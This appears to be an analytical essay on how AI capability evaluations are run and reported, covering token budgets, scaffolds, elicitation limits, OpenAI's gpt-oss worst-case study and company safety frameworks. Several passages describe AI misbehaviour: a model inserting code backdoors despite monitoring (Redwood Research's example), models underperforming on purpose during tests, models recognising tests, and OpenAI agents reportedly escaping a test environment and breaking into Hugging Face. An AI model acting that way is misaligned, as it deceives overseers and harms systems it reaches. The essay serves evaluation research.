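Some tasks require a change of approach that extra tokens don't produce. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with improving other AI models through further training. On a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's tokens, and the remaining tokens, about 11 million, added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent spent its extra tokens refining its initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

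### A low limit for the sake of comparison

AISI argues for large token budgets, but in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's.

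The limit also compensates for a shortage of hard tasks. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. Harder tasks would solve this problem without limiting the models, but they take work to build, and AISI would also need to time experts doing them.

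Using the same token limit for every model can bias comparisons if newer models make better use of long runs. AISI had earlier estimated, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A government that relied on the trend at the lower limit would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

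McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal token budgets across a wide range. This keeps the comparison fair at each budget and shows whether the gap between two models grows with the budget. Testing across the range costs more than testing at 2.5 million tokens, and old models may no longer be available to test, so a small fixed budget remains useful for continuing an old series of results.

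### The same model in two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold, or harness, can have a larger effect than any of the budget increases above. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for one model in two scaffolds.

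The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both at six reasoning settings:

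| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness, but they come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points.

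Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. A profile therefore can't add one number for the effect of more reasoning to another for the effect of a better scaffold.

In the Standard harness, the run at the maximum reasoning setting cost $26,098, less than the $49,791 for the run with no reasoning. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, so a tester with a limited budget would have had no financial reason to choose the lower-scoring Standard harness.

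OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

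Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widespread comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still very large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

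When Nikola Jurkovic compared scaffolds for METR, the result was very different. Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds. More elaborate software did not guarantee a higher score. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions and further copies rate the proposals, while Codex is mostly a simple loop.

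The commercial scaffolds had weaknesses when run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, noted that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thinks that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could improve the results moderately. He tested GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex, but doubts that the specialised version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

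The two cases probably differ because ARC-AGI-3's official harness removed the reasoning that OpenAI's models rely on to learn a game over many steps, whereas METR compared scaffolds that were all adequate for the task. If so, fixing a serious defect in a scaffold can change a score greatly, while switching between adequate scaffolds may hardly affect it. The tests used different models and tasks, so they can't confirm this explanation.

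### Reporting a curve instead of a score

To account for the effect of token budgets, AISI proposes publishing a curve of performance at every budget up to the largest one tested. McFadyen and colleagues build the curve by recording each attempt's best score and how many tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt counts as zero at any budget below that number of tokens and as its best score from there onwards. The curve's value at each budget is the average over all attempts.

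Suppose a tester makes five attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 1 million, another after 4 million, a third after 20 million, and two fail. The success rate is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% from 20 million onwards. A single score at 2.5 million tokens would have been 20%. The full curve lets readers look at small token budgets if they are interested in a cheap service, or at large ones if they are worried about a well-funded attacker.

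The slope at the end of the curve indicates whether the token budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half the budget and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, the slope is 3 divided by log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase. They call growth below 1 point weak. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

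A tester can read the score at every smaller budget from one long run, so a curve needs fewer runs than testing each budget separately. But this works only if the model would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. In METR's comparison, the software told agents how many tokens they had left. METR considered whether an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many solutions near the end. A model that knows it has only 2 million tokens might also choose a quicker method than one with 50 million.

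Along the curve, the budget b varies while the configuration c, the user u and the date d stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra would have one curve in the Standard harness and another in the Provider Adapter. Changing the feedback, the safeguards or the number of separate attempts would also produce a different curve. A curve labelled only with the model's name would leave out these choices, just as a single score does.

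The curve also doesn't directly measure the cost per success. AISI reports Irregular's proposal to calculate this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce one success, 100 at $10 produce 20, and 100 at $30 produce 24. The cost per success is $200, $50 and $125, respectively. An attacker who wants the most successful break-ins for the money would choose the middle budget. An attacker with one target might still pay for the largest, because it offers the best chance of success in a single attempt.

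### Which gaps ordinary users would notice

Most of the token-budget results compare weaker with stronger testing. Few chatbot subscribers would use 50 million tokens on one question, and no ordinary user can submit 999 answers and learn which are right. The results show how far a published score may fall below the maximal figure, but they don't measure the gap between that maximum and typical use.

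The curves credit a model with its best answer, but in ordinary use a person has to act on the model's final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored attempts without feedback by the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who keeps asking a chatbot to reconsider might therefore end up with worse advice.

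Repeated attempts also help more when the user can tell good answers from bad. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether its answers were right and 9.3 points when it didn't. A programmer can come close to the feedback condition by running the code and passing on the error message. Someone asking about symptoms usually can't check the answer, and people in the medical study described earlier did far worse than the same models working alone.

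The ARC-AGI-3 results relate more directly to ordinary use, because OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex use the two settings that raised the score. The official test gave the model worse conditions than paying customers get, so a published score can be lower than typical-use capability, even when readers take it as the model's maximum. But the test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, which few people use these products to play, so it is unclear how much the settings help with everyday tasks.

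METR ran Claude Code and Codex without their usual human user, so its comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary use than its subject suggests. It is better evidence of how much a tester gains by switching to a commercial scaffold. To measure the typical-use figure for these products, a study would need programmers using them on their usual tasks.

None of these comparisons measures the future-enhanced figure, but the scores at the high-budget end of a curve partly show what cheaper computing would add. If token prices fell by 90%, someone who can pay for 5 million tokens today could pay for 50 million and reach the model's score at that budget.

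## Whether an upper limit can be established, now or for the future

Developers use both the maximal figure and the future-enhanced figure as upper limits. A developer that reports a maximum of 40% wants readers to conclude that nobody will get more than that out of the model today, and one that forecasts 60% within a year wants them to conclude that nobody will get more than 60% by then. Testers can't observe either limit, because a test only shows what the model did under the conditions they tried.

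### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompt, tools and budget the testers tried. To show that the model can't do the task, they would have to test every combination available to anyone, and there are far too many.

Repeating a failed test gives an upper limit, but only for the configuration tested. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, testers can be about 95% confident that its success rate in that configuration is below 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would fail all 100 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Even this limit may not be reassuring, because at a 3% success rate, an attacker who could make 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

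Repeating a test with one scaffold, however many times, does not show how the model would perform with a different one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives more detail on the cybersecurity score that rose from 5% to 100%. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the task was to exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With the new scaffold, the model succeeded in 71% of cases with one attempt and 100% with several, so most of the rise came from the scaffold rather than the extra attempts.

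Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that today's evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found a model's best performance. They also point out that success on a test is limited evidence of how a model will perform on real tasks. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a test set will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but real tasks aren't drawn from the same pool as the test questions.

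They do accept a weaker kind of limit for misuse, where evaluators only have to find whatever an attacker could find. They consider this possible in principle, but think it extremely likely that evaluations at the time fell short.

### From a failed test to a claim about harm

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation in terms of this weaker limit. The evaluation produces a number that the model's score on some measure of harm should not exceed in a particular deployment. Evaluators reach that number in four steps, each of which rests on an assumption. The table uses Redwood Research's example of a model that might insert backdoors (hidden means of access) into a company's code. Its last column also draws on assumptions listed in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024).

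| Step | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk metric | The number of backdoors the model inserts | The metric covers the serious harm the model could do |
| Build a proxy task | Programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring | A model that fails the proxy task would also fail to cause the real harm |
| Elicit the capability | A red team prompts the model to carry out promising attacks | The red team gets at least as much out of the model as anyone would in the deployment |
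| Extrapolate | A cautious estimate of the number of backdoors in real use | The test results carry over to real use, and conditions there stay the same |

The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

The proxy task has to be something the model must be able to do to cause the harm. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can write a new exploit and treat failure as evidence that it can't break into networks. A model that fails might still get in with a stolen password. Evaluators therefore need to know the possible routes to the harm at least as well as an attacker does.

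Redwood Research compares the elicitation a red team could do with what lone-wolf terrorists could do, assuming a team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who might use the model, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research. But the team could not represent everyone who works on open-source AI.

Tests may also miss an ability because the model underperforms on purpose or because the testing has ordinary weaknesses. For example, developers often train models on human demonstrations, but a model may do better with a method that no person would use. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on a set of machine-learning research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training those agents to work like the experts could have lowered their results.

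Tests on password-locked models, described earlier, can show that an elicitation method recovers a known level of performance, but not whether a model can reach a higher level that nobody has seen.

Redwood Research's analysis applies to a fixed deployment. If people keep improving scaffolds and training methods, the developer also needs forecasts or repeated tests.

### Making developers state their assumptions

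In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models: that evaluators have considered all relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation was adequate. They list seven for future models, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for developers to react.

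They think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators would probably need an advantage over attackers, such as a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. It may also be too small against a state agency, whose abilities are hard to judge because the relevant information is classified.

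When a model might cause harm on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they would have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to show that they have done this, and think several of the assumptions about future models are impossible to justify with present knowledge.

Publishing the assumptions would take fairly little effort, and it would let outsiders see which part of a developer's argument is weakest. The second half of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is much more demanding, because it would stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions are very likely to be true. They believe some of these assumptions can't be justified today, so the rule would halt much of the work on the most capable models until the science improved. Redwood Research asks for less and would let companies that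 want to keep risk low make simplifying assumptions for now, provided these are clear and well motivated.

### OpenAI's search for a worst case

OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, which it released with open weights in August 2025, is one of the most detailed public attempts to find an upper limit. For the study, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

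The attacker in the study is a technically skilled group that can collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI compared its modified versions with o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. In biology it also compared them with three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, where it had the data, with human experts.

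In biology, the extra training raised many scores. The released model scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline. The modified version beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

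The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on the hardest set of hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI tried three further ways of raising the scores, and none added more than four percentage points. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of that set. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

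OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models in its comparison the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. This makes the comparison cautious about what gpt-oss added, but it doesn't show that OpenAI found the model's own limit.

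The cybersecurity failures leave some doubt about that limit. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, most of them came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on promising approaches. Under METR's guidelines, some failures of this kind would count as spurious. OpenAI says it did not expect training on hacking alone to help much, because it had already trained the model extensively as an agent. However, the study used only simple scaffolds, and a better one might still have fixed some of the failures.

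### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because the training took so many resources. The reviewers could therefore find weaknesses, but they could not check whether a second team would have reached a higher score.

METR (2025) was one of the reviewers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented and says OpenAI only partly addressed one, an urgent request for clear criteria for High. METR also asked OpenAI to show how scores changed with more inference compute, to separate refusals from lack of ability, and to check the test on laboratory protocols. An early version of that test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it.

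The protocol test was especially important because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 still fell short of the expert baseline, having beaten it on the other three. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a modified gpt-oss that performed about as well was also close, and a moderate error in elicitation could have changed the answer on whether it reached the threshold.

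METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published what a model must do to count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but can't tell how far it is from the threshold.

OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether the release was a good idea. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious group could then use a model it could not have produced itself. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before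 publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

### Forecasting what later work will add

Three kinds of evidence bear on how much later work might add to a released model's capabilities: an experiment with the underlying model held fixed, a forecast based on published techniques, and the record of many open-weight models.

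METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's success rate much more than METR's own work did.

METR lists reasons why these gains could be too high or too low. They could be too high because METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for the agents of the time, and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent had succeeded at least once. A wider range of difficulty would probably have shown smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent, so that model's score of 5% may be too low. The gains could be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out many obvious techniques.

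METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but the British institute found that newer models keep improving with far larger budgets. The small gain METR measured in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about how much later work could improve a current model.

Lifland and colleagues tried to turn published results into a yearly rate. Their central estimate, described earlier, was that enhancements add the equivalent of ten times as much training compute each year. They first estimated a gain for each of five kinds of enhancement, such as tools and prompting. They then sorted the five gains from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them:

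total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The constant M describes how well different kinds of enhancement work together. When M is 0, only the largest gain counts, and when it is 1, the gains multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues had almost no data on combinations and chose 0.6 largely by judgement, though they considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible.

The latest gains they give for the five kinds are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these, the formula gives a total of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, about 45,000 if it is 0.6 and about 2.4 million if it is 0.8. The same published evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of about 2,000, depending on the choice of M.

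Lifland and colleagues judged the data insufficient for other reasons too. They wanted to know how much one model improves over the years, but the published papers had tested different techniques on different models. Researchers were also using more and more computation for enhancements, so part of the apparent progress came from the added computation rather than from better methods. A model's gains should eventually shrink as people use up the easy improvements, but the data were too sparse to show when. The three researchers called for experiments that try many combinations of enhancements on a single model.

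*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses much more data, with thousands of results from open-weight models, including versions that different people trained from the same base model. For each level of training compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models do not exceed. For models trained with 10^24 operations, that score was about 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers fitted these ceilings to earlier models and checked them against later ones.

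The ceilings held up fairly well on four of the six benchmarks. Later models kept exceeding them in mathematics, and the ceiling for following instructions also moved, though less. The study warns that a new type of training could raise any of the ceilings. Raw models already scored fairly close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, which suggests that later training adds less on tests of knowledge than of reasoning.

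These ceilings have a serious weakness for safety purposes because about 2% of models score above them by design, and an attacker would choose one of those. The definition leaves out the highest scores because extreme scores are often unreliable, which makes sense for a company planning a budget. The models were also all tested in the same standard way, so the ceilings don't show what better scaffolds would add.

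### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

AI models, as well as people, now improve models' scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 builders, most of them models stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, to write scaffolds for it without retraining it. The questions came from four benchmarks on what people believe and want, such as where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The builders could practise on 5% of the questions, and the researchers kept the rest hidden.

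Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8%. With one, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the original score. The best run, with a scaffold written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, much lower than the smaller model with a good one.

Even the best of these runs did not reach the limit, since an existing scaffold designed by people raised the same model to 93.9%. The best scaffolds also corrected partly different mistakes. Together they fixed 97% of the questions that GPT-5.4-mini had originally got wrong, more than any one of them fixed alone. A tester who had tried only one builder would have reported too low a maximum.

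It is less clear that GPT-5.4-mini produced all of the improvement. Some scaffolds contained ordinary code that answered questions without calling the model, and scaffolds that did this more often tended to score higher. In one run that scored 87.9%, code and fixed rules answered essentially every question. That score reflects the builder's understanding of the benchmark more than GPT-5.4-mini's ability. An attacker wouldn't care whether the answers came from the model or the code, but a profile that credited the whole score to GPT-5.4-mini would mislead readers.

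The gains were largest where the model had most room to improve. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 76.1% and gained 11 points on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 with the same builders. The scaffold made Gemini-3.5-flash worse in 9 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks. The benchmarks have a regular structure that suits fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence about gains on open-ended tasks such as laboratory work.

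A stronger builder usually produced a better scaffold. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 71.1% at the builder's lowest reasoning setting to 85.6% at its highest. A forecast for an old open-weight model therefore has to allow for the release of new models that can write better scaffolds for it. This matters most when the new model has strong safeguards and the old one has none, because otherwise someone with access to the new model could often use it for the task directly.

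### Released models that researchers tested again

A more direct way to judge a claim that a model can't do something is to test the same model again later. The table compares first and later scores for several models. The first two rows come from results that Lifland and colleagues collected on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Test | First score | Later score | What changed |
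|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 48.1% | 86.9% | A scaffold that searches among possible solutions |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval | 67% | 94.4% | The same scaffold |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Exploiting buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | A new scaffold, with one attempt |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% | Better tools and prompts, and a choice among possible actions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | The model kept its earlier reasoning |

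GPT-3.5's score rose by 39 points in seven months, or about 5.5 points a month. The earlier safety-margin example assumed 1 point a month, which would have been far too little here. With the new scaffold, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 had done without one in most published tests.

Some of the rise may come from further training, because OpenAI updated both models during 2023. The scaffold also used roughly 80 to 170 times as much computation per answer. First scores can be unreliable too. Four papers reported scores ranging from 67% to 87% for GPT-4 on HumanEval without a scaffold. The later gain was only about 7 points when measured from the highest of these scores.

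In this small set, the largest increases followed first tests that used little or no elicitation. METR found the smallest gain, and it had started with a version of the model that OpenAI had already trained to act as an agent, running it in a working scaffold. A first score is therefore a better guide to future capability if the testers worked hard to raise it.

Researchers are also more likely to publish a retest when the score has gone up, so the table probably exaggerates the typical gain. None of the retests checked an earlier forecast. A developer could do this by recording a forecast at release, keeping the model unchanged, and retesting it a year later with the best tools available.

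### Claims of inability that hold up

Claims about an upper limit are best supported when the model is far from the threshold and the claim names a specific actor and covers a short period. For example, a developer might claim that a lone criminal using its public service won't be able to carry out a complete attack on a company's network in the next three months. This is believable if the model fails even the early steps with a skilled red team helping it, and the developer will test it again before the three months end.

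A low score doesn't always mean that a model is far from the threshold. One new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. A score of zero can be even less informative, because a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as one that completes none. Testers can measure the distance better by scoring each step, offering hints or adding easier versions of the task. They also need to know where the threshold is, which is why METR wanted OpenAI to publish its criteria.

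If evaluators name the actor who might misuse a model, they can compare their own ability to elicit its capabilities with that actor's, instead of searching endlessly for a maximum. They can make this comparison fairly well for a lone criminal and much less well for a state. For a model acting on its own, there is no actor to name, so a claim that the model lacks a capability depends almost entirely on a large gap between its measured performance and the level that would cause concern.

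A short period limits how much evaluators have to forecast. Three months leaves little time for new techniques to appear, and a developer that controls the weights can withdraw the model if one does. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss specified the attacker it assumed, but the published weights will remain available indefinitely. In August 2025, the study's conclusion was strongest for cybersecurity, where the modified model could not get through a simulated network without hints, and weaker for biology, where the model was already close to the threshold. In both fields, the conclusion becomes less reliable as scaffolds and training methods improve.

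## What rules ask for and what developers and researchers report

A claim that a model can't do something is easier to trust when it specifies who is using the model and what period it covers. Existing rules and company policies partly require this. Most call for a maximal elicited figure based on what a likely attacker could achieve. They are less specific about later improvements and rarely call for a figure showing what ordinary users get on average.

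### The European elicitation rule

Developers whose models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter covers elicitation. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risks of eliciting too little from the model and of the model deceiving its testers. Their elicitation must match both the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. They can adjust the compute, scaffold, tools and prompts, or fine-tune the model.

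The part about misusers turns the attacker argument into a rule. The part about expected use concerns the configuration, so if a developer plans to sell a model inside a coding product with a command line, testing it in a bare chat window is not enough. The Code gives equivalent scaffolding and tool access as examples, and it also covers products that already use similar models. A test in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness would not have met this requirement for OpenAI's models, because the harness removed reasoning that ChatGPT and Codex preserve.

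"Expected context of use" specifies the product but not the user, so a developer can follow the rule without measuring typical-use capability. For example, a skilled tester with exactly the tools that ChatGPT offers could do far better than a patient who leaves out half her symptoms.

Testing a model as misusers would run it can also require different tests from testing it as it is expected to be used. Someone who steals the weights will run the model without safeguards, whereas most customers will use it with safeguards on. Appendix 3.2 governs how signatories test but does not specify which of the resulting scores a public profile should show.

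The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. The Code doesn't set the margin's size, so two developers with the same score could apply very different margins and both claim to have followed the rule.

California's SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the exact wording of a framework matters under this law, companies have a reason to keep it loose.

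### What the companies' frameworks require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), testers try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get out of the AI. They use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving.

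OpenAI's figure is a maximal one with an allowance for future gains, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the allowance is. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test and OpenAI considers 60 dangerous. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would add 2 points for later improvements, which would leave the model below 60, or 15, which would put it above.

Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he doesn't consider it much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

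OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Its agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Astra had also come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. "With the right tools and access", it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a finding about maximal capability because it assumes the model has those tools and that access.

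OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. The same maximal figure can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on who will use the model and what it can access.

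OpenAI also has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. The capability chapter of the GPT-6.2 system card has no section on manipulation, so a profile based on the legal document would cover different domains from the one in the card.

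Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines its critical levels by what a model could do without additional mitigations, which again points to a maximal figure. Google DeepMind (2025) describes tests meant to give early warning and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This works as a safety margin, although its size is again unclear. In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains alongside the critical ones.

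Google applied the margin to Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model of autumn 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" the unmitigated model approaching its first critical level for cyberattacks. Google said the same about biological information. This wording is cautious in two ways, since the model only has to be near the level and Google only has to be unable to rule that out. It also gives developers a reason to test well, because weak tests can rule out very little. But this holds only if developers don't treat a model's failure under poor elicitation as enough to rule out the danger.

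An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and to test models without safety training. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. Of the policies described here, this version came closest to asking for a future-enhanced figure as well as a maximal one.

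Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including delaying Mythos and publishing extensive reports and system cards.

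Much of the detail now appears in periodic reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. As part of its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

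Mowshowitz sees all the leading companies moving towards such "holistic" assessments, in which they run many tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it doesn't. Holistic assessment has an advantage when a single score is unreliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a rule that a score of 60 triggers stronger protections.

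### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

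Companies scored particularly low on analysing and evaluating risk, with a median of 17%. A company that combined every rival's best commitments would have reached only 39%. On risk treatment, which includes comparing test results with thresholds set in advance, the median was 21% and the combined score was 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, it is hard to say how large a safety margin should be.

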